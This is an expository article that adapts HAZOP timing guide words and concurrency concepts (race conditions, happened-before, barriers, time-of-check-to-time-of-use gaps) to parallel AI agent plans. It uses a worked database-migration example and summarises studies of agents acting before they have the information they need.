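# Timing, concurrency and interleaving hazards in AI agent plans

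## Guide words for timing and order, and how agent plans run

A plan has a timing hazard when it can do harm even though each step is right by itself, because a step comes too early or too late, lasts too long, or happens in the wrong order relative to another step. Chemical engineers have searched written procedures for such hazards since the 1960s. The same search now matters for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task by choosing actions, passing them to other software and reading the results. An agent's plan often looks like an operating procedure, with a numbered list of steps. But several agents may work through several lists at once, and the files and databases they rely on can change while a model is still choosing its next action.

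### How a procedural HAZOP works

Engineers review procedures using the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the British chemical company ICI devised in the early 1960s. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, chemical firms widely adopted the method after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people, and the oil, food and water industries followed. In many HAZOPs, reviewers examine equipment pipe by pipe, asking what would happen if there were more flow or less pressure. In a procedural HAZOP, a team applies a fixed list of guide words to each step of a written procedure to find harmful deviations. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes*, call this the oldest form of HAZOP and trace it to two questions: what happens if someone skips the step, or performs it wrong?

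The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets out the method in IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). A team divides what it is studying into parts, such as pieces of equipment, clauses in a contract or steps in a sequence of operations. For each part, the team writes down the design intent, meaning what that part should do. It then goes through the guide words, which are prompts such as "early" or "after" that the team combines with a step to suggest how the step could go wrong. Each combination gives a deviation, which is a departure from what the step was meant to do. The seven basic guide words are no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. Many pairings make no sense (for example, "more" does not apply to switching off a pump), and IEC expects a study to leave some of them blank.

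The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) suggest a team of about five to eight people under an independent chair. When a deviation is credible, the team works out what could cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards already exist, before deciding whether to recommend a change. The team should also record safeguards even where no action follows, so that nobody later removes one out of ignorance.

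One worksheet in Bridges and Clark describes a hazard caused by the order of steps in a procedure. The procedure tells refinery operators what to do when cooling water fails. In step 2 they shut off the feed to two reactors by closing its valves, and in step 3 they stop the pump that drives the feed. The team reviewing the procedure asked what would happen if someone performed step 2 wrongly, and found that the written order was the most likely cause of trouble. An operator who follows it closes the valves while the pump is still running, which can wreck the pump's seals, cause a leak and create a fire hazard over a small area. The team noted in the safeguards column that operators usually stop the pump first in practice, and recommended moving step 3 ahead of step 2.

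Bridges and Clark are consultants who lead such studies, so they have a reason to stress the need for them, but their figures give a rough idea of the risk. In their own compilation of 47 major accidents over 23 years, 66% happened during start-up, shutdown, maintenance and other non-routine work, which typically takes up 5% or less of a continuous plant's year. They put the chance of a worker making a mistake when following a procedure above 1 in 100, and as high as 1 in 10 per task when people are tired, out of practice or rushing to restart.

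Reviewing a procedure with guide words is slow. At a polyethylene plant that Phillips rebuilt in Texas after an accident that killed 24 people, a team met 40 hours a week for two and a half weeks to apply the seven guide words to about 700 procedural steps. That is between eight and nine minutes a step for one pass through the steps in their written order.

### Words for the clock, for order and for duration

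None of the seven basic guide words is about time, though a team can stretch "more" and "less" to cover it. IEC therefore offers four others. "Early" and "late" are relative to clock time, while "before" and "after" relate to order or sequence. IEC defines them in little more detail than this. A team may also add its own words, but only before the examination starts.

Early/late and before/after are easy to confuse, because in ordinary speech a step taken before its turn is "early". Bridges and Clark use the word this way when they define the guide word "out of sequence" as performing a step too early in the sequence. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, stay closer to IEC. For them, early and late mean that the timing differs from the intention, while before and after mean that someone carries out a step,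 or part of it, out of sequence. The distinction is worth keeping because a step can start on time and still come before something it should have followed, if that other thing was slow.

The IEC's four words don't cover duration, so practitioners usually treat time as a quantity that can be too large or too small. In a University of Idaho textbook's grid of guide words, "more" time gives "too long/too late" and "less" time gives "too short/too soon". Haugen and Rausand add "faster" and "slower", and Bridges and Clark include speed in their definitions of "more" and "less".

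Putting "too long" and "too late" in one cell does little harm when a single crew works through a single list. If heating takes twenty minutes too long, draining starts twenty minutes late, and either word leads the team to the same problem. The distinction matters when something else is running on its own schedule, because a step can then begin on time and in the right order but do harm by continuing. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) keeps the two separate. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a related hazard method that starts from the commands a controller gives. It has one category for commands that come too early, too late or out of order, and another for commands that are stopped too soon or applied too long. This arrangement is better for plans with parallel parts.

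The table applies all six words to one step of an imaginary procedure: at 14:00, once the tank is full, heat it for 30 minutes, then drain it.

| Guide word | What it concerns | Deviation for the heating step |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Clock time | Heating starts at 13:40 |
| Late | Clock time | Heating starts at 14:30 |
| Before | Order | Heating starts before the tank is full |
| After | Order | Heating starts after someone has drained the tank |
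| Too long | Duration | Heating goes on for 50 minutes |
| Too short | Duration | Heating stops after 10 minutes |

Bridges and Clark report that teams seldom use the full list of guide words, since most tasks do not need that much scrutiny. For less hazardous or simpler work, they recommend a shorter version with only two prompts, "step not performed" and "step performed wrong". This version has no separate prompt for wrong order, which is one of several errors that "performed wrong" might bring to mind.

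### One line of steps, and people who can see the plant

All these versions assume that the procedure is a single sequence of steps and that the people who carry it out can see what they are working on. The guides rarely include this assumption because it is so natural in a chemical plant.

ASEMS Online describes a "step by step" study of a batch process, in which the team works through all the guide words for one step before starting the next. For each step the team has to know the state of the equipment, any interlock (a device that blocks an action while some condition holds), the condition for moving on, and any watchdog, such as an alarm that sounds if the step is not finished within 30 minutes. Most of this list carries over to software. But it assumes that the work is at one particular step at any moment, so "out of sequence" simply means that someone has moved a step up or down the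 list.

A team also can't easily examine what the list leaves out. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), a white paper from a process-safety company, quotes the standard's warning that a study can only consider parts that appear on the design representation, which is the drawing or text the team is working from. For a procedure, that text is normally the instructions for one job.

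Procedural HAZOP does partly address parallel activity. According to ASEMS Online, it is widely used for simultaneous operations. Haugen and Rausand also reproduce a guide word from the human-reliability specialist Barry Kirwan, "interference effects from others", for cases where other staff doing their own tasks at the same time are likely to affect the work. But this guide word only reminds the team to consider other people, and the team still has to work out which of those people's steps could happen at which points in the work.

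Much of the method relies implicitly on the second half of the assumption, that people can see the plant. Bridges and Clark want a senior and a junior operator on the team, and suggest walking through the procedure in the plant beforehand. In the cooling-water worksheet, one safeguard against a valve left open is that an operator in the field may hear fluid rushing through it. Another safeguard, as the pump example showed, is that operators quietly ignore a bad instruction. Bridges and Clark say a procedure needs to be about 95% accurate, and that people tend to make up for the remaining 5%.

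They also advise teams to skip any step that begins with a word like "ensure", "check" or "verify". Such a step guards against an error elsewhere, so it will appear in another step's safeguards column anyway. The advice saves time, and it is reasonable when the person who checks a gauge stays in front of it.

### How an agent carries out a plan

An AI agent has a much narrower view of its surroundings. A language model takes in text and produces text, and a surrounding program connects it to everything else. The program gives the model the task, the plan and a record of what has happened so far. The model generates reasoning, which may take seconds or minutes, and then a tool call, which is a request to read or change something outside the agent, such as listing the files in a folder or running a database command. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the record. The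 model then starts again from the longer record, until the task is done.

The agent therefore has only a series of snapshots to go on. A file listing in the record shows the folder as it was when the software made the listing, and the listing doesn't change if someone empties the folder a minute later. Some systems insert a notice when something of interest changes. Without one, the model can't pick up the change in passing, the way an operator hears a valve. It can learn of the change only by making another call, and it will make that call only if something in the plan or its own reasoning prompts it to.

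Many systems allow asynchronous tool calls, whose results arrive later while the agent goes on with other steps, because waiting for each result would be slow. For example, an agent might start a long test run and edit documentation in the meantime. An agent can also start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of a task, often in parallel with others. The parent writes instructions, the subagent works through its own cycle of reasoning and tool calls, and then it sends back a report. Each subagent usually keeps its own record, so two subagents working in parallel do not see each other's steps unless someone has built a channel for it or one of them happens to look at something the other has changed.

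The numbers in the plan fix only the order of steps within each list. How steps from different lists interleave depends on how long each model spends reasoning, how busy the servers are and how large the files are. These vary from run to run, and the plan usually mentions none of them.

### Reads, writes and interleavings

Electrical engineers, and later programmers, ran into this difficulty long before there were agents, and their vocabulary fits agents well. The term "race condition" was in use for circuits by 1954.

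A read takes in a value without changing it. A write changes something, which includes creating or deleting a file. Shared state means files, records or systems that more than one agent, program or person can change. Two activities can interfere through a shared item only if at least one of them writes to it.

An interleaving is one particular order in which the steps of parallel activities take place. Each activity keeps its own internal order, and the steps of the others may fall anywhere in between. Suppose that a shared file holds the number of customer complaints resolved today, and that it stands at 0. Two subagents each resolve one complaint. Each then reads the number, adds one and writes the sum back. With one read and one write apiece, there are four steps and six possible interleavings:

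- In two of them, one subagent reads and writes before the other begins. The file ends at 2, which is correct.
- In the other four, both subagents read 0 before either writes. Both write 1, and the file ends at 1.

This is a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on an order or timing that nobody controls. Both subagents followed their instructions exactly, and each one's record shows a successful write. Four of the six possible orders give the wrong total, but that proportion doesn't measure how often the fault occurs. If the two subagents normally finish minutes apart, the wrong total may turn up once in hundreds of runs, so a passing test is weak evidence that the plan is safe. Extra logging added to find the fault can also hide it by changing the timing.

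Making the read and the write a single atomic operation fixes this small case. An atomic operation runs as one unit, so nothing else can happen partway through. Either subagent can then go first, and both orders give 2. But the order of atomic operations can still affect the result. If one subagent sets a complaint to "open" and another sets it to "closed", each in one atomic write, the record keeps whichever value was written last.

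Few lines in an agent's plan are atomic. A single numbered line such as "update the customer table" may stand for thousands of separate reads and writes over many minutes, with pauses between tool calls while the model reasons.

### A migration and a clean-up

An online shop's main agent has two jobs. The customer table in the shop's database needs a migration, which is a change to its structure, and the backup disk is running out of space. The agent starts two subagents at about the same time and gives each a list.

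| Step | Action | Reads or writes |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Check that last night's backup is complete | Reads the backup |
| A2 | Pause customer writes; the pause ends by itself after 20 minutes | Writes the setting that blocks customers' changes |
| A3 | Change the table, which takes 10 to 25 minutes | Reads and writes the customer table |
| A4 | Test the changed table | Reads the customer table |
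| A5 | Resume customer writes | Writes the setting that blocks customers' changes |
| B1 | Choose backups not marked as in use | Reads the list of backups and their marks |
| B2 | Delete the chosen backups, last night's among them | Writes to the backup disk |

Subagent A's list follows ordinary good practice. The subagent checks the backup first, in case the change damages customers' data and the data has to be restored. "Customer writes" are changes customers make through the shop, such as adding a new address or opening an account. Pausing them prevents customers from altering a row while the subagent is rebuilding it, and the time limit ends the pause if the subagent crashes before A5. The subagent runs its tests before it allows customer writes again.

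Subagent B's list is also cautious. Old backups are a sensible place to look for disk space because they are large and most will never be needed again. B1 skips any backup marked "in use", but last night's backup has no such mark.

Each list looks sound when read alone from top to bottom. But the lists don't specify how A's steps are ordered relative to B's, and only some of the possible orders of the seven steps leave the shop without a backup when it needs one.

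## Early, late, before and after when steps run in parallel

Subagent A works through its list in order, so A2 always follows A1, and B2 follows B1 for the same reason. The two lists fix the order of 11 pairs of steps, ten in A's list and one in B's. Another 10 pairs take one step from each list, and the plan leaves their order open. B2 might come before A1, after A5 or anywhere in between. Because the plan has no single sequence, it is unclear what "early" or "out of sequence" would mean for B2.

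### What "happened before" means

Computer scientists have a standard definition for this situation. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, considered processes that run separately and communicate by sending messages. Each process is a series of events in a fixed order. Three rules then determine whether one event "happened before" another:

1. If a and b are events in the same process and a comes first, then a happened before b.
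2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

Two events are unordered if neither happened before the other. Lamport calls such events "concurrent", which can mislead because they may be an hour apart. Saying that a happened before b means that a could have affected b through some chain of steps and messages. Lamport points out that until a message arrives, a process can have information at most about what another process was planning to do. Likewise, subagent B could have a full copy of A's list and still be unable to tell whether A has reached A2 or finished long ago.

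Lamport defined the relation for the events of a single run. The same rules, applied to a plan, give the orders that hold in every run. The main agent's instructions to the subagents are messages, so sending them happened before all seven steps. After that, no message passes between A and B, which leaves all 10 mixed pairs unordered.

Sorting a run's log by time puts all seven steps in a single sequence, but the plan allows other sequences, and next week's run may produce one of them. Lamport similarly points out that different sets of the numbered clocks he proposes for ordering events can all be correct and still produce different sequences. These sequences have only the partial order in common, meaning the order of those pairs where one event happened before the other.

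### The guide words restated

For the heating step in the earlier example, "early" meant 13:40 instead of 14:00. A clock time doesn't work for B2, because whether it is safe to delete the backup at 14:10 depends on how far A has got by then. In a parallel plan, the guide words therefore have to refer to events and conditions.

| Guide word | Question in a parallel plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Can the step run before the event that makes it safe? | B2 deletes the backup before the test in A4 has passed |
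| Late | Can the step run after a condition it needs has ended? | A3 starts after the 20-minute pause in customer writes has run out |
| Before | Can the step run before a step in another agent's plan? | B2 deletes the backup before A1 looks for it, so A stops |
| After | Can the step run after a step in another agent's plan? | B2 deletes the backup after A1 has found it complete, so A carries on without one |

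Clock time still matters when a condition depends on it, as the pause does. But the reviewer now also needs to know what makes each step safe, and procedures seldom include that information. B's list, for example, has no mention of A4.

The same fault can also look early from one list and late from the other. Suppose B2 runs between A2 and A3. A reviewer of B's list would call the deletion early, because A4 has not passed yet, while a reviewer of A's list would call the table change late, because the backup it depends on is gone. Neither reviewer can find the fault without the other list.

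For "before" and "after", a reviewer has to compare each step with every step in the other agents' plans. That means 10 pairs for the shop, 48 for three subagents with four steps each, and 1,000 for five subagents with ten. The reviewer can rule out many pairs quickly because the two steps share no item that either one writes to. In the shop's plan, the only pair left is A1, which reads the backup, and B2, which deletes it.

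That pair can cause trouble even if A1 runs before B2 and correctly reports a complete backup. Until the test passes, A may need the backup to restore the customer table if the change goes wrong, a step that appears on neither list. So the reviewer also has to work out how long A1's result must stay true, which here is until A4 passes.

### Counting the orders

If parallel lists have n1, n2 and so on steps, and no list waits for another, the number of possible interleavings is

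(n1 + n2 + ...)! / (n1! × n2! × ...)

The exclamation mark means factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The top line is the number of ways to arrange all the steps. Dividing by n1! keeps only the arrangements that have the first list's steps in their proper order, and the other divisions do the same for the other lists. The shop has one list of five steps and one of two, so there are 7! / (5! × 2!) = 21 possible orders.

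The number of possible interleavings grows very fast as subagents and steps are added. Three subagents with four steps each have 34,650 interleavings. Five subagents with ten steps each have about 4.8 × 10^31, and a computer checking a billion of them a second would need more than a quadrillion years. People can't review that many orders by hand, but there are methods for searching them without listing every one.

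Twenty-one orderings are few enough to work through by hand. B2 can fall in any of six places relative to A's steps. B1 only has to come before B2, so the later B2 runs, the more places B1 can go.

| When B2 runs | Possible places for B1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before A1 | 1 | A1 finds no backup and A stops |
| Between A1 and A2 | 2 | Unsafe |
| Between A2 and A3 | 3 | Unsafe |
| Between A3 and A4 | 4 | Unsafe |
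| Between A4 and A5 | 5 | Safe |
| After A5 | 6 | Safe |

An order is unsafe if it leaves the shop without a backup when it might need one. This happens when B2 falls after A1 and before A4, as it does in 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 of the 21 orders. The shop loses data only if the change to the table also goes wrong.

It is safe to finish either plan before starting the other. If A finishes first, nobody needs the backup any more. If B finishes first, A stops at A1 because the backup is missing, which is annoying but puts no data at risk. A reviewer who reads one list to the end and then the other is considering one of these two orders, so they will find nothing wrong.

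As with the complaints file, the orders are not equally likely, so 9 out of 21 does not mean a 43% chance of trouble. Suppose both subagents start at 14:00, A1 is done by 14:01, the test in A4 passes at 14:20, and B usually takes about three minutes. B2 will then almost always fall in the unsafe stretch, but if the main agent starts B an hour later, B2 never will.

The fraction also depends on what counts as one step. Lamport leaves that choice open, so one event can be the running of a subprogram (a self-contained part of a program) or of a single machine instruction. A3 takes 10 to 25 minutes, and B2 could easily run in the middle of it. Treating the start and end of A3 as two steps gives 28 orders, of which 14 are unsafe. The unsafe share rises from 43% to 50%, although the danger to the shop is the same. The count is useful because it shows that unsafe orders exist and that B2 falls between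 A1 and A4 in all of them.

### Agents that go ahead too soon

Two sets of experiments published in 2026 give an idea of how often AI agents act before they have what they need.

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split computing problems among teams of 2 to 100 agents, giving each agent only a share of the data. To find the largest number overall, for example, the agents had to tell each other what they had. A run succeeded only if every agent submitted the right answer. The agents worked in rounds, and a message sent in one round arrived at the start of the next. The 1,620 runs covered 30 problems, six team sizes, three ways of communicating (direct messages, broadcasts and shared files) and three open-weight models from 2025.

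For each problem, Liu and colleagues set a minimum number of other agents that an agent had to reach before answering, and counted any earlier answer as premature. In one team of 100, an agent submitted after contacting only 28 others and answered 208, when the correct answer was 114. Liu and colleagues examined the logs of about 300 runs, about half of which had succeeded. Premature submission was the most common fault, occurring in 112 runs, or 37.2% of all those examined.

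*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *Silo-Bench*, attributes premature submission to missing barriers, which are points where agents must wait for one another. It also attributes 67.1% of failures in the benchmark to concurrency, but that figure is the sum of the 37.2% and the 29.9% of runs in which the agents ended up with different answers. Both are shares of all the runs examined, not just the failures. The sum also counts 67 runs twice because they had both faults. Counting each run once gives 135, or about 45% of the runs examined.

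Barriers would not have fixed all of those runs, since in 86 runs the agents had received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues think the main weakness is reasoning, including poor judgement about when an agent has enough information. This is consistent with the case for barriers, because agents that misjudge when to stop waiting are the ones that most need a barrier to make them wait.

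The rate for ordinary work is probably lower, because the problems in *Silo-Bench* make agents unusually dependent on each other. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises a 2025 study of about 1,600 records from seven multi-agent frameworks. Premature termination made up 6.2% of the failures the study labelled, and agents not realising the work was over made up 12.4%.

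The other experiments involve newer models and a more familiar task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each of 4, 8 or 16 simulated users their own agent and had the agents arrange something together, such as a food delivery or a holiday rental. In each of 25 scenarios, one user had a request that affected the others. In one scenario, four colleagues share a $92 dinner budget. One colleague has coeliac disease and has left a note asking the team not to spend the budget on expensive certified food for him, because two plain gluten-free side dishes will do. An order that respects the note costs $91.90.

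All the agents ran at the same time and had 21 minutes to place the order. They could message each other, but a message reached an agent only when that agent's current turn ended, and a turn could include many tool calls. So an agent could place the order while a message about the order was still waiting to reach it.

Across four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the request had gone out to the ordering agent beforehand in 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order, but it was in that agent's context (the text the model works from) at the moment of ordering in only 47–67%. The final order respected the request 56–68% of the time when it was in context and 19–36% of the time when it was not. If the request had been sent but had not arrived when the agent ordered, then sending it and placing the order were concurrent in Lamport's terms, even though the sender had written earlier by the clock.

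Paliskara and colleagues then repeated runs in which the order had gone against the request, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In some of these reruns, the ordering software had a guard that blocked orders while the ordering agent had unread messages.

| Change for the rerun | Opus 5: request respected | Sonnet 5: request respected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated lead can order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
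| No ordering with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same guard, plus notes on each person's items and sign-off by each person's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The top row shows how much depends on chance. When Opus 5's failed runs were run a second time with nothing changed, almost half came out right. Putting one agent in charge of ordering made almost no difference, presumably because a lead can order too soon as easily as any other agent.

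These percentages count only reruns that ended in an order and passed some validity checks. This could make the guard look more effective than it is if it caused some teams to run out of time, but the effect is too large for that to explain it. Even if every excluded rerun counted as a failure, Opus 5 would have respected the request in at least 61% of reruns with the guard and at most 43% without it. Reading the messages may not account for the whole gain, since agents that had the request in context still went against it about a third of the time or more.

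Written instructions helped but didn't solve the problem. In a separate set of runs, the researchers put house rules in every agent's instructions, including one that nobody should order until everyone had something in the cart. The share of runs that respected the request rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's teams still left someone out of 16.7% of the orders they placed, down from 27.7%. A single agent acting for all the users, which had no messages to wait for, respected the request in 88% of runs with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5.

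### Barriers and joins

The guard makes a step wait for something, which programmers have done for decades in a few standard ways. A barrier is a point where parallel activities wait until all of them have arrived. A join is a point where a parent waits for the activities it started to finish. A simpler method is for one step to wait for a message from another list, while the sender carries on without waiting.

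Each of these adds a "happened before" link between the lists and so removes some of the possible orders. In the shop's plan, any of the three can remove all nine unsafe orders.

| Arrangement | Possible orders | Unsafe orders | Who waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 21 | 9 | Nobody |
| B2 waits for a message that A4 has passed | 11 | 0 | B, before deleting |
| Barrier after A4 and B1 | 10 | 0 | Whichever subagent arrives first |
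| Main agent joins A, then starts B | 1 | 0 | B, from the start |

The message is the best choice here. With the barrier, A might have to wait after A4 for B to finish choosing backups, and the shop's customers couldn't save changes in the meantime. A join is the easiest to understand and review because it leaves only one order, but it removes all the benefit of running the two jobs at once.

The condition also has to require a message that the test passed, not just that it finished, because the shop needs the backup most if the test fails.

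Steps can run in the wrong order even when every request goes through the main agent. Lamport describes how this can happen when a central scheduler handles requests in the order they arrive. Suppose A asks the main agent to mark last night's backup as in use, then tells B that it has asked. B then asks for permission to delete every unmarked backup. If B's request arrives before A's, the main agent will approve the deletion, even though A asked first.

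A plan can also easily wait for slightly the wrong thing. The guard in the group-order experiments holds an order back for messages that other agents have already sent, but not for messages they are still composing. The sign-off rule goes further by requiring approval from the agent of each person with items in the cart, and that approval lapses if the person's items change. But a person whose agent has not added anything yet has no items to approve, so the order can go ahead without them.

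A barrier takes as long as its slowest member. If each of ten subagents has a 90% chance of finishing within five minutes, independently of the others, the chance that all ten have finished by then is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Running everything in sequence takes even longer. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system called MegaAgent took 800 seconds with groups of agents working in parallel and 4,505 seconds without this parallelism.

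Badly chosen waits can stop a plan completely. If B2 waits for A4, and someone later adds a rule that A3 must wait for B2 to free disk space, no possible order remains. The two subagents then wait for each other indefinitely.

A missing participant has the same effect. In another experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, where agents shared a computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. A barrier that needed an action from all sixteen would seldom have opened. Lamport's own method for keeping processes in step has this weakness too, since it needs every process to take part, and a single failure halts the rest. He adds that failure only makes sense in terms of physical time. If A goes silent, B cannot tell whether it has crashed or is still changing a large table. B can only wait for a set period and then give up,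 so the plan depends on a clock again. If that period ends without a message from A, the safe course for B is to leave the backup where it is.

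## The gap between checking a condition and acting on it

B can wait for a message from A because the main agent wrote both lists. But people and programs outside the plan control many of the things an agent relies on, and they don't wait for the agent. A customer can change an address at any moment, and an airline can raise a fare while the agent is still reading the page. Often the agent can only check a condition and then act, and the condition may change in between. The time between the check and the action is the check-to-use gap. Security researchers call the resulting flaw TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use".

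### File names that point to something new

Researchers studying operating systems described the flaw in the 1970s. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, analysed how it arises in Unix. Their main example is a program that runs with an administrator's full powers but saves data in an ordinary user's file. It should write to a file only if that user could have done so without help, so it makes two requests to the operating system:

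1. May this user write to the file called /tmp/X?
2. If so, open the file called /tmp/X for writing.

The operating system looks up a file's name separately for each request, so a check and a later open can both work correctly but apply to different files. Suppose a program checks that a user may write to /tmp/X, and someone then replaces that file with a link to the system's password file. When the program opens /tmp/X, its own permissions let it open the password file, even though the user has no right to change it. Several versions of the terminal program xterm had this flaw.

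According to Bishop and Dilger, a program is at risk only where two conditions both hold. The programming condition is that the program leaves an interval between a check and an action that relies on it. The environmental condition is that someone untrusted can use that interval to change what was checked. The same program can therefore be safe on one computer and unsafe on another, depending on who can alter the folders it uses.

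A path name such as /tmp/X is a set of directions. The operating system starts at the top folder and follows each part in turn, so a change to any part can lead somewhere else. Bishop and Dilger write w(I, x) for the statement that an untrusted user can change what x refers to during the interval I. For a file f inside folders d1 to dn, they prove that

w(I, d1/d2/.../dn/f) = w(I, d1) or w(I, d2) or ... or w(I, dn) or w(I, f)

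One badly protected folder in a file's path is enough to make the whole path unreliable. Unix also has file descriptors, direct references that a program receives when it opens a file. A descriptor stays attached to the same file even if the path later leads to a different one. If a program opens the file first, then checks and writes through the descriptor, it writes to the file it checked.

Finding these gaps automatically is hard. Bishop and Dilger wrote a simple scanner and ran it on the source code of sendmail, a mail program with a history of security problems. It reported 24 possible gaps, and five were real. Many of the others were pairs of operations that could never both run, for example because they were on different branches of the program. Bishop and Dilger also point out that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it contains an exploitable flaw of this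 kind.

Both conditions hold in the shop's plan. With the timings used earlier, A relies on its check for about 19 minutes, and B can delete the backup at any point in that time. B also has a gap between B1 and B2. If somebody marks last night's backup as in use during that gap, B will delete it anyway.

### When the same action comes to mean something else

Agents also refer to things indirectly. A browser agent may click "the point 400 pixels across and 300 down" because that is where it last saw a button. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the flaw for such agents. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent looks at it, and s_u its state when the agent's action takes effect. Bind(a, s) is the actual element or value that action a refers to in state s. The flaw occurs when

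s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The hazard occurs when the page changes and the same action then refers to a different target or value. Jiang and colleagues give an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement can load late and cover part of the page, so that a click meant for an article opens the advertiser's site. If the advertisement had appeared in an empty margin, the page would have changed but the click would still have opened the article.

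This definition is too narrow for some plans. In A3, "change the customer table" refers to the same table whether or not the backup still exists. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) covers this case by testing whether the condition that makes the action safe still holds when the action takes effect. For A3, that condition includes having a backup, so the action can become unsafe even if its target doesn't change.

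### Gaps in everyday office tasks

There is little research on this flaw in AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, lists only two papers on it, one by Jiang and colleagues and the other *Mind the Gap* by Lilienthal and Hong (2025). *Mind the Gap* introduced TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack (workplace chat) accounts.

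Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from an existing test of agents. They dropped those designed to test a different security problem and those with fewer than two tool calls, since a gap needs a check and a later action. Each of the 66 remaining tasks came with a reference plan, meaning a correct sequence of tool calls. They read these plans by hand and labelled 56 of the tasks as vulnerable, because a later call depended on something an earlier call had read still being true.

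The figure of 56 measures only how common the programming condition is. How often anything goes wrong also depends on whether anyone else is likely to change the inbox or calendar, so few people would worry about a two-second gap between checking a private calendar and acting on it.

They then tried three remedies, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the main model:

- **Detection.** GPT-4o read the descriptions of the tools and labelled the pairs of calls that could form a vulnerable check and use. A monitor then looked for those pairs in each plan. It found 25% of the vulnerable tasks from the reference plans, and 14% from the plans that the agent itself produced.
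- **Rewriting the request.** A model reworded each user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **Joining tools.** The software combined two calls into one tool, so that it could make the second without going back to the model. In the Slack tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

The sendmail scanner raised too many false alarms, whereas the monitor misses most of the gaps because it uses only the tool descriptions. For example, "read the calendar" followed by "send a message" is vulnerable only if the message depends on what was in the calendar, which the tool descriptions don't show.

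Joining tools works much better, but it has two limits. First, it removes the model's thinking time without locking anything, so another program can still make a change during the remaining 0.07 seconds, even though Lilienthal and Hong describe the joined calls as atomic. Second, the model can no longer consider the result of the check, so joining suits only cases where a fixed rule can decide whether to go ahead.

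With all three remedies in place, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is surprisingly low, since hand labeling found 55 of the 66 plans vulnerable. However, the monitor's hit rate was 14%, and 14% of 55 is about 8, which is 12% of 66. The 12% therefore probably counts only the runs that the monitor flagged, which would mean the number fell from about eight runs to five.

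### How likely a change is to fall in the gap

A simple model shows what a shorter gap is worth. Suppose that relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate r, and that the gap lasts for a time w. Divide the gap into n very short slices. The chance of a change in any one slice is about rw/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without a change is (1 − rw/n)^n. As the slices become shorter, this approaches e^(−rw), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one change during the gap is therefore

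1 − e^(−rw)

The table gives some examples.

| Gap | Chance at one change a minute | Chance at one change an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds (two joined tools) | 0.12% | 0.0019% |
| 1.70 seconds (two separate tool calls) | 2.8% | 0.047% |
| 10 seconds (a browser agent choosing an action) | 15% | 0.28% |
| 19 minutes (from A1 until A4 passes) | Almost 100% | 27% |

When the gap is short, the chance that a change falls in it is roughly r × w, the rate of changes times the length of the gap, so cutting the gap to a twentieth cuts the risk to about a twentieth. But small risks add up over many actions. An agent that uses joined tools 1,000 times spends a total of 70 seconds in gaps. If changes happen once a minute on average, there is a 69% chance that at least one falls in a gap.

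The timing of changes is often related to what the agent is doing, although the model assumes the two are independent. Advertisements tend to load a few seconds after a page opens, just when a browser agent is deciding what to do. In the shop, the main agent starts both subagents together, so the deletion falls in A's gap nearly every time. If the daily clean-up came at a random time, it would have only a 1.3% chance of falling in that 19-minute gap.

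The rate r should also include only changes that matter to the action. Two agents with the same gap on the same busy page can face very different risks if one needs a price and the other the page's title.

### Ten browser agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues tested what agents do when something changes during the gap. They gave ten popular open-source browser agents 14 cases each in a benchmark called DynWeb. Nine cases used purpose-built pages that changed on a fixed schedule while the agent was still choosing its action, and the other five used real websites.

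| Kind of change | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A late advertisement pushes an item down the page, and the agent clicks the advertisement | 7 of 10 |
| Values | A fare rises from $500 to $700 after an agent with a $600 limit has decided to buy | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time login code runs out before the agent enters it | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three passed every layout case and failed the rest, because they select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen, so the click still lands on the button if it moves. A file descriptor has a similar advantage over a path name. Selecting by identity doesn't help when a fare changes, because the "buy" button is still the right button after the price has gone up.

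Some of these failures matter more than others. In two of the real cases, an agent had to report the price of Apple's shares or of bitcoin, and failed if the price had moved by the time it answered. A person reading the numbers aloud would often fail too. Jiang and colleagues timed the changes on the built pages, so the failure counts don't measure how often agents meet such changes in normal use, but they do show that none of the ten agents had a reliable way to notice them.

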